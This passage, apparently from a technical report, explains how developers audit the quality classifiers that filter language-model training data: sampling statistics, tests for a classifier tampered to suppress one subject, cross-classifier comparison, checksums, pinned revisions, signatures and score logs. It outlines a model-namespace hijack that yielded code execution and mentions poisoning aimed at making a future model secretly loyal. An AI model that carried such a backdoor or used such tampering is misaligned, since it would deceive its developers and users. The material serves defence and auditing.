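Reading a random sample therefore tends to find common faults but miss rare ones. The same formula shows that a clean sample can't rule out rare faults. The climate researchers found no relevant papers among 90 high-confidence rejections, but if 3.3% of all such rejections had been relevant, a sample of 90 would still have contained none 5% of the time. At that rate, a pile of 2,000 rejections would contain about 65 relevant papers.

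How documents are sampled can greatly affect what a reader finds. In the Slovak corpus, the agent's seven rules matched 6.10% of the documents but 16.31% of the words, because the suspect documents tended to be long. These figures are upper limits, since the study's labels did not confirm one of the seven suspicions. The unconfirmed group, apparently a farm of machine-translated pages, made up 0.28% of the documents and 3.22% of the words. A reader who picked documents at random would need about 1,070 for a 95% chance of seeing one of these pages, but only 92 if the chance of picking a document were proportional to its length. Because a language model learns from every token, sampling by length also better represents the text it trains on.

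Developers can also sample more heavily where they expect trouble, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Reflection transcribes PDFs with a model that occasionally gets stuck repeating the same text. The company built a detector for these failures, but a uniform sample would have contained too few of them to test it. It therefore took extra pages from the types and risk levels where failures were more likely, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection. If risky pages had a 1 in 100 chance and others a 1 in 10,000 chance, each sampled risky page would count as 100 pages and each of the others as 10,000. With these weights, the detector caught 92.0% of the failures and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages.

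### Sampling within a subject

Suppose someone has tampered with a classifier so that it rejects 99% of pages about one company's safety record, but only 90% of similar pages. Pages about that company's safety record make up 1 in 100,000 of the pool, so a developer who reads 300,000 random documents will see about three. The tampered classifier would reject all three 97% of the time, but an untampered one would do so 73% of the time (0.9³), so three rejections are very weak evidence of tampering.

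It is far more effective to search the pool for the subject and run a random sample of the matching pages through the filter. In a pool of 9.7 billion documents, there would be about 97,000 such pages, and 200 are enough. At the normal rate, the filter should reject 180 of them. If it rejects 198, the difference can be expressed as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected results:

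*z* = (198 − 180)/√(200 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 18/4.24 ≈ 4.2.

By exact calculation, a filter with the expected rejection rate would have about a one in five million chance of rejecting 198 or more of the 200 pages. The developer should then read the rejected pages, because this probability doesn't show whether they should have been rejected. They might all be copies of one press release or come from one badly formatted site. In that case the 200 decisions would not be independent, and the z-score would exaggerate the evidence.

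The result also depends on where the expected 90% comes from. The average for the whole pool is often a bad choice. In Reflection's pipeline, the rule-based filters removed 68.3% of the tokens from general English pages but only 15.4% from STEM pages. If a scientific subject lost 60% of its text, that would look normal compared with general English pages, but alarming compared with other STEM pages. The best comparison is with pages in the same language, with the same format, length and kind of source. For one company's safety record, that means pages about other companies' safety records.

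Rejection rates differ between similar subjects even when the filter works properly. If the true rates for comparable subjects typically vary by four percentage points around 90%, adding this variation to the sampling error raises the standard deviation from 2.1 points to about 4.5. The nine-point difference then gives a z-score of only 2.0. Testing more pages would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the differences between subjects. The developer would have to find closer comparisons or rely on reading what the filter keeps and rejects.

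Tampering could affect any subject, so a developer may want to test many of them, but more tests produce more false alarms. With 1,000 subjects and a test that wrongly flags an honest filter 5% of the time, about 50 subjects would raise an alarm by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required z-score from about 1.6 to 3.9. A score of 4.2 would still raise an alarm, but 2.0 would not. The developer could instead retest each flagged subject on a fresh sample. Only two or three of the 50 false alarms should recur, few enough for someone to read the pages. Neither method can detect tampering that affects only subjects the developer didn't test.

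### Does a reader's judgement predict training value?

Using reading to choose between filters, rather than just to find faults, assumes that the documents people approve of are the ones that help a model. Li and colleagues tested this assumption by having 16 AI graduate students and professors label 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model. Three people labeled each document. The instructions asked them to consider the tasks that the model would face. The examples of good documents included a recipe for noodles with mushrooms and an article on whether to buy a travel guide. On average, two readers agreed on 71% of the documents, and all three agreed on 281.

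The team then measured how well various filters matched the majority labels and compared this with the CORE scores of models trained on each filter's output. The best and worst fastText filters both had an AUC of about 0.73. The filter that asked a language model whether each document was helpful matched the readers most closely, with an AUC of about 0.82, but the model trained on its output had a CORE score of only about 28.5%, against more than 31% for several fastText filters. The team found no clear relationship on most individual tasks either. The team suspects that people would choose documents that are too similar.

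The Arabic results also provide only weak support for human judgement. AlOtaibi and colleagues filtered their corpus with the classifier that had best matched their annotators, and the average benchmark score rose from 34.03% to 34.29%. In a later comparison, their repeated runs on each dataset typically varied by about 0.3 points, so a gain of 0.26 points could easily be chance.

Reflection's evidence is more favourable. Reflection compared two public classifiers with two of its own in three tests of judgement. In the first, the classifiers predicted a judge model's keep-or-reject labels on ordinary web pages. The second used a small set of documents with clear answers, hand-picked to expose particular weaknesses, such as a tendency to reject well-written pages on taboo subjects. The third compared each classifier's ranking of about 100 documents with a judge model's ranking, based on comparing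 the documents in pairs.

| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection, fastText | Reflection, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked documents (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking (Spearman's coefficient) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

On the hand-picked documents, FineWeb-Edu's classifier did little better than chance. But it scores educational value, and a page can be well written without teaching anything. Reflection's classifiers also had an advantage in the first test because they were trained on labels from the same judge model. Reflection reports that the order of the classifiers carried over to its training runs. The three tests give different results on whether DCLM's or FineWeb-Edu's classifier is better, but both of Reflection's classifiers beat both public ones in all three.

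The two sets of findings are compatible, partly because the filters differed much more in one comparison than in the other. Li and colleagues' fastText filters agreed with the readers about equally well, so that agreement could not be used to predict which filter would train the best model. The four classifiers in Reflection's comparison ranged from near chance to an AUC above 0.9 on the hand-picked documents, and a gap that wide is more likely to produce a measurable difference in training.

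The documents differed too. Li and colleagues used random pages that had already passed rule-based filters, which had removed most of the obvious rubbish, and the readers often disagreed about the rest. Reflection chose pages with clear answers. Its judge model matched the hand-picked labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues' readers agreed 71% of the time, which would be a kappa of only 0.42 if each had called half the documents good. Labels that uncertain are a poor basis for choosing between two reasonable filters.

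Readers also can't see how a page fits into the rest of the corpus, so a filter could agree with them about every page it ranks highly and still select a thousand similar recipes. Agreement with readers may therefore be a poor guide to which of two competent filters will produce the better model, but a developer who reads the rejected pages can still catch a filter that deletes most of the good mathematics.

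## The case for comparing independent classifiers

People can read only a tiny part of a corpus, and a second classifier can show them which pages to read. Classifiers trained by different people on different examples are unlikely to share all their faults, so a good page that one wrongly rejects will often pass the other.

Suppose two classifiers each misjudge 5% of a million documents, and their mistakes are unrelated. The first makes 50,000 mistakes, and the second repeats only 2,500 of them. The two disagree about 95,000 documents, which include the other 47,500 mistakes by the first. A reviewer would therefore find one of the first classifier's mistakes in every two disagreements, compared with one in every 20 documents chosen at random. Finding the disagreements doesn't require knowing the right answers, and small classifiers need little enough compute to run on the whole pool. The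 comparison also makes tampering harder to hide, since an attacker would have to alter both classifiers in the same way.

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) used a comparison like this to test the rule-based filters for *Nemotron-CC*, a web dataset from NVIDIA. They ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on text from before and after the rules were applied and found that the rules had removed 18.1% of the tokens in pages scoring 3 or higher. This disagreement pointed to a possible fault in the rules. They then trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, and the results supported the classifier over the rules. Exempting the high-scoring pages from the rules raised the MMLU score from 54.1% to 57.5%, while the average on other tasks fell from 60.9% to 60.6%.

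### Three measures of agreement

Rank correlation suits classifiers that score on different scales. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) used Spearman's rank correlation to compare language models' scores for the educational value of pages with human scores. A version of Gemma 3 ranked documents better than any other model they tried, but it was relatively poor at assigning the exact scores.

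Overlap measures agreement at the threshold, where the filter acts. It is the number of documents that both classifiers keep, divided by the number that at least one keeps. Two unrelated classifiers that each keep 10% will both keep 10% of 10%, or 1% of the corpus. At least one keeps 10 + 10 − 1 = 19%, so their overlap is 1/19, or 5.3%. For unrelated classifiers that keep shares *p* and *q*, the expected overlap is

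*pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*).

If two filters each keep a random half of the corpus, about 33% of the documents kept by at least one will be kept by both. An overlap of 33% is therefore no better than chance for two filters this lenient, but well above chance for two strict filters that each keep only a small share of the corpus.

The share of documents on which two classifiers make the same decision can also mislead. Two unrelated classifiers that each keep 10% will make the same decision on 82% of documents, because both reject 81% and both keep 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

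κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of identical decisions and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If the two classifiers have half their selections in common, they agree on keeping 5% of the corpus and rejecting 85%. Their decisions therefore match on 90% of the corpus, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

### How far existing classifiers agree

Su and colleagues ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on a Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. At least one classifier rated 11.36 million documents as high quality, but the two agreed on only 1.15 million of these (10.1%). In a related test, the classifiers kept about 8% and 11% of the text. If those shares also apply to documents in this snapshot, it contained about 65 million documents, and two classifiers choosing independently of each other would both have selected about 580,000. The actual overlap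 is only about twice that, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.10.

The two classifiers also favored different websites, with only 368 sites appearing on both lists of the 1,000 from which each selected the most pages. Encyclopedias and dictionaries ranked high on FineWeb-Edu's list, while DCLM's included the blogging site LiveJournal, with 36,521 pages, and a fan fiction site, with 5,499.

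In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that scores educational text on six dimensions, including factual accuracy, engagement and suitability for secondary schools. They compared its scores with FineWeb-Edu's on 322 million documents, using Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The correlations ranged from 0.04 for engagement to 0.33 for secondary-school suitability. Together, the six dimensions explained only 23% of the variation in the FineWeb-Edu score.

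These figures probably understate the agreement, because all the documents had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter. Removing low-scoring documents narrows the range of scores and weakens correlations. If two scores with bell-shaped distributions had a correlation of 0.6 over a whole pool, their correlation among the top 10% of documents on one score would be only about 0.3.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* compared classifiers by website. For each site, it took the median score from each classifier and the share of pages that had passed GneissWeb, a filter from IBM. The Spearman correlation between the median score and the GneissWeb pass rate was 0.53 to 0.54 for classifiers from the Nemotron-CC project, 0.29 for the FineWeb-Edu re-implementation and −0.06 for DCLM's classifier. The medians came from about five pages per site, so noise alone would limit the correlation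 to about 0.9, even for a classifier that matched GneissWeb perfectly.

The same study found that DCLM's classifier favoured non-English sites, giving them a median score of 0.29, compared with 0.0005 for English sites. One of the Nemotron-CC classifiers favoured English sites, with a median of 0.49, compared with 0.37 for non-English sites. DCLM's classifier was trained on English text, so its scores for other languages may mean very little. A developer who had already removed the non-English pages would not notice this bias, but one who applied the classifier to a mixed pool might unintentionally fill the corpus with non-English pages.

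### Different aims and shared faults

Two classifiers may disagree because they measure different things, so low agreement doesn't show that either is faulty. FineWeb-Edu's classifier identifies school-level teaching material, while DCLM's identifies text that resembles helpful answers and explanations. A clear blog post about repairing a boat might deserve a low score from the first and a high score from the second.

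Some documents also have no clear right answer. Ali and colleagues had three trained people score each of 511 pages from 0 to 5, and at least two gave the same score on 78.5% of them. The team reread the few pages whose scores differed by more than three points and concluded that their educational value was highly subjective. To decide which of two classifiers is wrong, a developer needs other evidence, such as a training run or the hand-picked documents with clear answers that Reflection used.

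Two classifiers may agree because they share a fault, so high agreement doesn't show that both are sound. If they were trained on labels from the same annotator, or use the same embedding model, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Ali and colleagues trained small classifiers on labels from three large models made by different companies, but all the classifiers used the same embedding model. They performed well in most of the 35 languages tested but noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the embedding model had been trained on little text in those languages. Comparing the three classifiers would not reliably reveal a weakness that came from the embedding model.

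*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* provides evidence that classifiers agree more when their training data comes from the same sources. The researchers ranked French web pages with a classifier trained on French and with classifiers trained on other groups of languages, all using the same embedding model. For each group, they trained one version on good examples from the same collections as the French classifier's and another on good examples from a wider set of collections. The table shows each version's Spearman correlation with the French classifier.

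| Training languages | Same collections | Wider set of collections |
|---|---|---|
| Romance, including French | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Uralic | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Nordic | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Germanic | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Slavic | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Indo-Aryan | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Agreement was higher with the same collections in every group, though only barely for the Nordic languages. The researchers warn that the classifiers may be recognising features of those collections, such as Wikipedia's formatting, instead of quality in general.

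Agreement also did not predict the results of training. A model trained on pages chosen by the French classifier averaged 40.9% on benchmarks. The average was 41.5% with the Nordic classifier, which had a correlation of 0.88, and 40.6% with a classifier trained on Romance languages other than French, which had a correlation of only 0.71. These differences are too small to rank the classifiers, since retraining the French classifier on a different random sample of examples lowered its result by 0.8 points.

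### Finding a normal level of disagreement

Classifiers disagree even when nothing is wrong, so a developer has to know how much disagreement is normal before treating it as a warning. The developer also has to compare the classifiers subject by subject, because the agreement rate over the whole pool does little to reveal targeted tampering. If a subject makes up 1 in 100,000 pages, reversing every decision on it would change that rate by at most 0.001 percentage points.

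For each subject, the developer calculates the share of pages that each classifier rejects and subtracts one from the other. Comparable subjects show how large this gap usually is and how much it varies. In the earlier example of one company's safety record, an excess of nine percentage points was weak evidence of tampering, because rejection rates normally varied by four points between subjects. A second classifier can help because it should also reject more of the company's pages if they are unusually poor.

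How much this helps depends on whether the two rejection rates rise and fall together from subject to subject. If each varies by *s* percentage points and their correlation is *r*, the standard deviation of the gap is

*s*√(2(1 − *r*)).

The next table gives the results for *s* = 4 and an excess of nine points, assuming the developer runs both classifiers on every page about the subject, which makes sampling error negligible.

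| Comparison | Standard deviation, in percentage points | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Second classifier, *r* = 0.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Second classifier, *r* = 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Second classifier, *r* = 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the z-score is high enough to stand out even among 1,000 subjects, but below 0.5 the second classifier makes the test worse. The ideal second classifier therefore measures the same thing as the first but has a different origin, and these requirements conflict. FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers have different origins, but they agree so little about individual pages that they may be a poor pair for this test. Two versions of one classifier would agree more closely, but a fault in their shared annotator or embedding model could affect both. A reasonable compromise is to keep the written definition of quality and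 change the annotator, the example pages and the embedding model.

The developer should also calculate the normal gap separately for each language, because mixing languages can mislead. The crawling study compared DCLM's scores with a measure of how central each site is in the network of web links. The correlation was −0.083 across all sites but +0.064 among English sites.

### Reading the largest rank changes

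Developers can also use disagreement to choose which documents to read. They rank the same pool with both classifiers and read the documents whose ranks differ most. The cross-lingual study did this with French web pages, and several of its examples show what could not be seen from a single average score.

A page about a small park in Paris began with long tables of opening hours, followed by the history of the neighbourhood and the planting. The French classifier scored it at 0.0001, below the 0.045 needed to reach its top 10%, but the Nordic classifier scored it at 0.35, above its own cutoff of 0.027. The tables probably caused the French classifier's low score, and a developer could look for the same kind of mistake on other pages. In another case, the French classifier scored an online shop's empty-basket page at 0.67, while the Nordic classifier scored it at almost zero.

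Other changes reflected a preference for certain subjects. A report about a sprinter reaching a semi-final fell 304 million places under the classifier trained on Romance languages other than French. The report was clear and informative, so a developer who wanted news in the corpus would have reason to reject that classifier, however closely it agreed with other classifiers on average.

A few striking examples can suggest a general pattern that isn't there. The French classifier put a page of fluent nonsense, including a phrase about "a bottle of life", near the top of its ranking, at 65,072nd place. A classifier trained on many languages ranked it 18.7 million places lower. The researchers suspected that multilingual training helps a classifier recognise nonsense, and tested this on 10,000 grammatical but meaningless texts written by a language model. The effect appeared in French, was much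 weaker in Spanish and did not appear in Chinese.

A small change in rank that moves a page across the threshold can matter more than a fall of millions of places that leaves a page above it. Developers should therefore also read random samples of the pages that only one classifier keeps. They need another sample from the pages that both reject, because a fault the two classifiers share produces no disagreement.

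### Combining classifiers

When classifiers disagree, the developer has to decide which documents to keep. Su and colleagues wanted more text than one strict filter would leave, so they gave each document the highest rating it received from any of three classifiers. One was DCLM's, and the other two shared training pages and an embedding model but used different annotators. Separately, the three rated 9%, 11% and 14% of the tokens as high quality. Together they selected 25%, not far below the 30% expected if their ratings were independent.

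Models trained on the combined selection averaged 59.4% on nine tasks, compared with 58.4% for DCLM's classifier alone. This lead comes from a single test of social reasoning, without which DCLM's selection would be slightly ahead, by 61.5% to 61.1%. The main benefit of combining the selections was more than twice as much text with little or no loss in benchmark scores. However, the combined corpus also includes the pages that each classifier wrongly accepted.

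Garrod and colleagues did the opposite and kept only pages that scored above the median on all three measures: accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. This left 16.1% of the documents, compared with the 12.5% expected if the scores were unrelated and 50% if they were identical. In single training runs, the average score on nine benchmarks rose from 38.1% with ordinary FineWeb-Edu text to 39.0% with the stricter selection. But the rule also discards accurate, well-organised pages that fall just below the median for engagement.

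When filtering unsafe material, a developer may accept wrongly removing many items to avoid missing a harmful one. To build *MONET*, a dataset of 104 million captioned images, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) removed every image that any of three detectors flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe. This removed 1.19 million images, about 1% of the pool. They then used a separate embedding model to find the 100 images most similar to a small set of known unsafe ones, inspected them and found no more harmful content.

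Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of unsafe images and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones, and a filter removes any image that at least one of them flags. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the filter misses 0.1% of unsafe images and wrongly removes about 3% of safe ones. If all three miss the same unsafe images, the filter still misses 10%.

The rule also determines how much damage one tampered classifier can do. If every classifier must approve a page, the tampered one can remove a whole subject. If one approval is enough, the other classifiers can keep the subject's good pages, but the tampered one can let in pages that all the others would reject. Under a majority vote among three, the tampered classifier affects the outcome only when the other two disagree, but they may disagree often. FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers disagreed on 90% of the pages that either one selected, and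 a third classifier would decide the outcome for all of those.

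## The case for fixing versions and keeping a record of every score

A developer can test a classifier by training models on its output, reading the documents it rejects and comparing it with other classifiers. These tests cover one version of the classifier with one set of settings, and the results may not hold for a later version, even one with the same name. The developer therefore needs to check that the model filtering the corpus is the one that passed the tests. This check takes much less work than the tests, since a laptop can confirm in seconds that a small classifier's file hasn't changed.

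A developer may discover a fault in a filter months after running it. With a record of every decision, the developer can list the affected documents and restore the good ones. Otherwise, the developer may have to filter the whole pool again, which is possible only if the pool still exists.

### What has to stay the same

The score a model produces depends on its tokenizer as well as its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The tokenizer splits text into pieces and passes the model a number for each. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of European-language models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, explains how one tokenizer setting can change what a text means. Some tokenizers convert superscripts to ordinary digits, and if they also split numbers into single digits, the model can't distinguish 2³ from 23. A classifier with such a tokenizer would misread many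 pages of mathematics, even if its weights were good.

The prompt matters for any model that follows written instructions. FineWeb-Edu's annotator, for example, might have scored technical pages higher without the instruction to look for school-level material.

The truncation length is how much of each document the model reads. With a limit of 512 tokens, a classifier might read only the opening hours on the page about a Paris park that the French classifier scored so low, but with a limit of 2,000 it would also read the history.

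Numerical precision determines how finely a computer can distinguish between values. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent 2.484, 2.5 and 2.516, but nothing in between. If the threshold is 2.5, a page with a score of 2.497 fails in 32-bit precision but passes in bfloat16, because the score rounds to 2.5.

A model's numerical precision can change even if the developer doesn't edit any code. Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models, used to load weights in 32-bit precision unless the user chose another format. Version 5 (*release notes*, 26 January 2026) defaults to the precision named in the model's configuration file, as Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains. After the upgrade, a classifier whose configuration file specifies bfloat16 would run in 16 bits by default.

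Other software updates can change the input. DepScope, a site that collects release notes, lists a change in how Transformers resizes images for one family of models. The old code dropped the decimals, so a calculated width of 383.9 pixels became 383, while the new code rounds it to 384. According to the notes, users should "expect light numerical differences".

Finally, the developer has to fix the threshold. DCLM's benchmark score fell when the team used the same classifier but kept more documents, so an ablation at one threshold doesn't justify using another.

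### Checksums and pinned revisions

A cryptographic checksum, or hash, is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, reads the file in 64-byte blocks and mixes each block into a running 256-bit value. The final value is the checksum, usually written as 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different checksum. Changing "hello" to "Hello", for example, changes the first eight characters from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

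The developer computes the classifier's checksum when testing it, saves the result separately, and computes it again before each filtering job. If the two match, the file is the same, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 checksum. A match doesn't show who made the file. A checksum published beside a download gives little protection against an attacker who controls the page, since the attacker can replace both.

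A pinned revision specifies which version of a model to download. Hugging Face stores models in Git repositories, which keep a history of changes to their files. Git gives each saved version, or commit, a hash computed from the files and the preceding history. *Download files from the Hub* explains that Hugging Face's library downloads the latest version from the main branch by default. Users can instead request a specific branch, a tag such as "v1.0", or the full hash of a commit.

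On Hugging Face, a model's owner can add new versions to a branch or move a tag, so only the commit hash always refers to the same files. An answer in the site's forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* distinguishes the revision a user requested from the commit that the software loaded. The developer should record the commit, because "main" alone won't identify the model after the owner updates it. A developer who pins the commit still relies on Hugging Face to supply the right files, but can check them against separately saved checksums.

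### When a model's name changes hands

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that someone else can take over the name of a model that a pipeline already uses. Hugging Face identifies each model by its owner's name and the model's name. When an owner deleted their account, anyone could register the owner's name and upload a different model under the same full name.

If the original model disappeared with the account, pipelines that used it would fail until someone registered the name again, and those failures might alert their developers. Developers get less warning if the owner first transferred the model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and pipelines keep working after the old account is gone. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same request fetches the attacker's model.

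The researchers demonstrated this on cloud platforms from Google and Microsoft, both of which offered models whose original owners had deleted their accounts. For each demonstration, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to their computers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. The demonstrations do not show that criminals had used the method. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without owners and blocking their deployment.

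An attacker could influence training data without breaking into a computer if the replacement were a working quality classifier that gave low scores to one subject. A pinned commit would protect the developer, because the new repository wouldn't contain that commit and the download would fail. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend checking important models and then copying them to storage that the developer controls. The copy keeps the filter working if the original disappears, which pinning alone can't do.

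### What a signature adds

A digital signature is evidence of who released a model. The signer makes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for signing models.

The signing software computes a hash of every file in the model, including its weights, configuration and tokenizer, then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it. To verify the model, the recipient recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the public key. If an attacker swaps the tokenizer, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and editing the manifest to fit makes the signature invalid.

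The recipient must also know whose signature to expect, because someone who took over an abandoned name could sign a replacement model with their own key and produce a valid signature. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a guide from the signing-tool project Sigstore, therefore gives commands in which the user specifies the expected signer and the service that confirms the signer's identity.

Model signing is fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the tools in April 2025, and the standard followed in June. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, reports that NVIDIA is already adopting it for its model catalogue. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that these signatures cover stored model files but not the history of their training data. Maruseac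 and Wickens's group is working with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, to add information such as training data sources. The coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out the broader aim of tamper-proof records about models.

Checksums, pinned revisions and signatures can show that a file is unchanged and who signed it, but not that the model was sound when the developer adopted it. If someone tampered with a classifier before the developer downloaded it, the checksum would still match on every later check. It would also match if the classifier had an accidental error or a bias that the original tests missed.

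### A minimal score record

The developer can trace a filter's decisions by saving one short record for each document at each filtering step. The table shows a made-up example.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Document hash | 7c1e… | Identifies the exact text |
| Model hash | b40a… | Identifies the weights, tokenizer and configuration |
| Settings hash | 19d3… | Points to a saved file with the prompt, truncation length, precision and software versions |
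| Raw score | 2.47 | Allows a new decision without running the model again |
| Threshold | 2.50 | Shows the rule in force |
| Decision | Reject | Shows what happened to the document |
| Date | 14 March 2026 | Links the decision to a particular job |

Suppose the filter scored 2 million pages in March and rejected 1.8 million of them. In June, the developer discovers that a configuration error made the classifier read only 128 tokens of each page instead of 512. The developer searches for rejections with the faulty settings hash, retrieves those 1.8 million pages, and scores them again with the correct length. If 90,000 now pass, the fault had removed them, and they must still go through any later filters. Re-scoring the 200,000 accepted pages would also find any that the fault had let through.

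Developers can correct some faults without rerunning the classifier. If the threshold was set to 2.8 instead of 2.5, the wrongly rejected pages are those with raw scores from 2.5 up to 2.8, and the developer can list them from the record. Restoring them also requires their text, because a hash only identifies a page.

### Re-scoring a fixed reference set

The developer can also save a fixed set of documents, say 10,000, with the scores they received when the classifier passed its tests. Before each large job, the classifier scores them again, and the developer compares the new scores with the saved ones. This comparison can reveal faults that a checksum of the weights would miss, such as a new software version that changes how the tokenizer works. It is also useful when another company runs the model and the developer can't compute a checksum of its weights.

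Small differences in scores are normal because computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a different chip, software version or number of documents in a batch can change the order of millions of additions.

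These differences can alter many decisions in a large pool. If 10% of documents score within the half-point around the threshold, and scores typically move by 0.005, the share of decisions that change is about

(0.10/0.5) × 0.005 = 0.001.

That is 0.1%, or 9.7 million documents in a pool the size of Olmo 3's after deduplication. If pages cross the threshold in both directions and the changes don't favour any subject or language, this should do little harm, because a page just above the threshold is probably no better than one just below it.

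The developer can find how much scores normally vary by running the unchanged classifier on different chips and batch sizes. The largest changes matter as well as the average, because an average change of 0.0005 across 10,000 documents could mean that every score moved by that amount, or that five scores moved by a full point and the rest stayed the same. The second result would need an explanation, particularly if the five documents were about the same subject.

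Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend a similar test in which developers plant known malicious samples that a filter should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have replaced the filter or made it less accurate. Neither test reliably detects changes that affect only subjects it doesn't include. If a change affects only 1 in 100,000 pages, a random reference set of 10,000 pages has about a 10% chance of containing an affected page. A checksum would detect any change to the filter's file, whatever subjects the change affects.

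### What developers keep

The records that developers keep can be far from complete. The Salamandra team computed a quality score for the web documents in its corpus and removed those below 0.8. Each document in the corpus has an identifier, a language label and, if it came from the web, its address. Other labels mark possible problems, such as very short text or many symbols. But the team did not save the data from before filtering ("The original raw data was not kept"), and it will keep only the final version of the dataset.

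The team did publish its filtering software, though Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers don't. An outsider could therefore run the filters on the same Common Crawl snapshots and look for good pages scoring below 0.8. This would be harder for websites the team crawled itself, because their pages may have changed or disappeared. C4's unfiltered version is better suited to such checks.

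Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers log every filter and change they apply to their data, so that they can investigate problems found later. For text written by a model, the log should also name that model. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, regular checks of the stored files' hashes, and approval from more than one person before a filter changes.

Developers can make changes to a log detectable by including in each entry the hash of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. They could hide the change by recomputing every later entry, so the developer keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere that people who can edit the log can't reach. This method can't detect an entry that was false when the software first wrote it.

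Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) tentatively proposes tamper-proof tracking of all the data used to train a model. Forethought, a research organisation, is concerned that someone could insert hidden training examples that make a powerful future model secretly loyal to them. Under its Plan A, a company tracks all training data, prevents anyone from replacing a deployed model, and audits the finished model. Plan B leaves out the tracking, and Plan C consists only of audits. Forethought suspects that the leading companies are currently at Plan C. It argues for research now partly because, if tracking proves necessary, companies may have to start building the systems well before the danger arises.

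A log of everything that enters training would help expose added documents, but a tampered filter can also do harm by removing documents. The log would not show those removals, so the developer also needs to record the scores of rejected documents.

### Storage, privacy and legal exposure

The score records take little space. The three hashes in the table take 32 bytes each and the other four fields take about 13 bytes together, so each record is about 109 bytes. Records for one filtering step on 9.7 billion documents would take about 1.06 terabytes, roughly the size of one copy of Beam's weights at two bytes per parameter. If the average page is 5 kilobytes, the text of the same documents would take 48.5 terabytes before compression.

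Developers can save space by recording where each page is in Common Crawl instead of storing the text, though they then depend on the archive to keep it. They could also keep a random 1% of rejected documents and every document that scored close to the threshold. This would be enough to estimate how many good pages a faulty filter had removed, but not to restore them all.

The work involved may be a bigger obstacle than storage. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their security measures would slow developers down and that companies may be reluctant to adopt them. They also suggest separating the teams responsible for different filters so that few insiders understand the whole pipeline, but warn that this could produce worse filters and concentrate power among those few.

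Privacy is a stronger reason not to keep every rejected document. For example, the Olmo team removed academic PDFs that contained sensitive personal data, and storing them would undermine that decision. According to Salamandra's datasheet, web pages may contain phone numbers, health details and identity numbers, and it is impractical to notify everyone concerned or manage how long each person's data is kept. A developer may also have a legal duty to delete some material, such as illegal images, as soon as a filter finds it.

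A reasonable compromise is to put the hashes and scores in a permanent log and the text in ordinary storage, where staff can delete it after a fixed period or on request. Hashes aren't completely private, because anyone with a copy of a page can compute its hash and check whether it appears in the log. The developer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash.

Records can also create legal risk. A log showing which copyrighted pages a company collected, scored highly and used could help someone suing it. But the log could also help the company prove that it had rejected a disputed page. A company that keeps no records loses that defence and the ability to trace its own mistakes.

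## Do small training runs predict what a filter does at full scale?

Developers who judge filters by training runs usually train small models, then use the winning filter for a model that may cost thousands of times as much. They seldom learn whether they chose correctly, because that would require training a second full-size model on data from a losing filter. Reflection, for example, predicted Beam's loss from a curve fitted to smaller models, and the prediction held over four orders of magnitude of compute. This is good evidence that the company could forecast the results of its own recipe, but it doesn't show whether another filter would have produced a better model.

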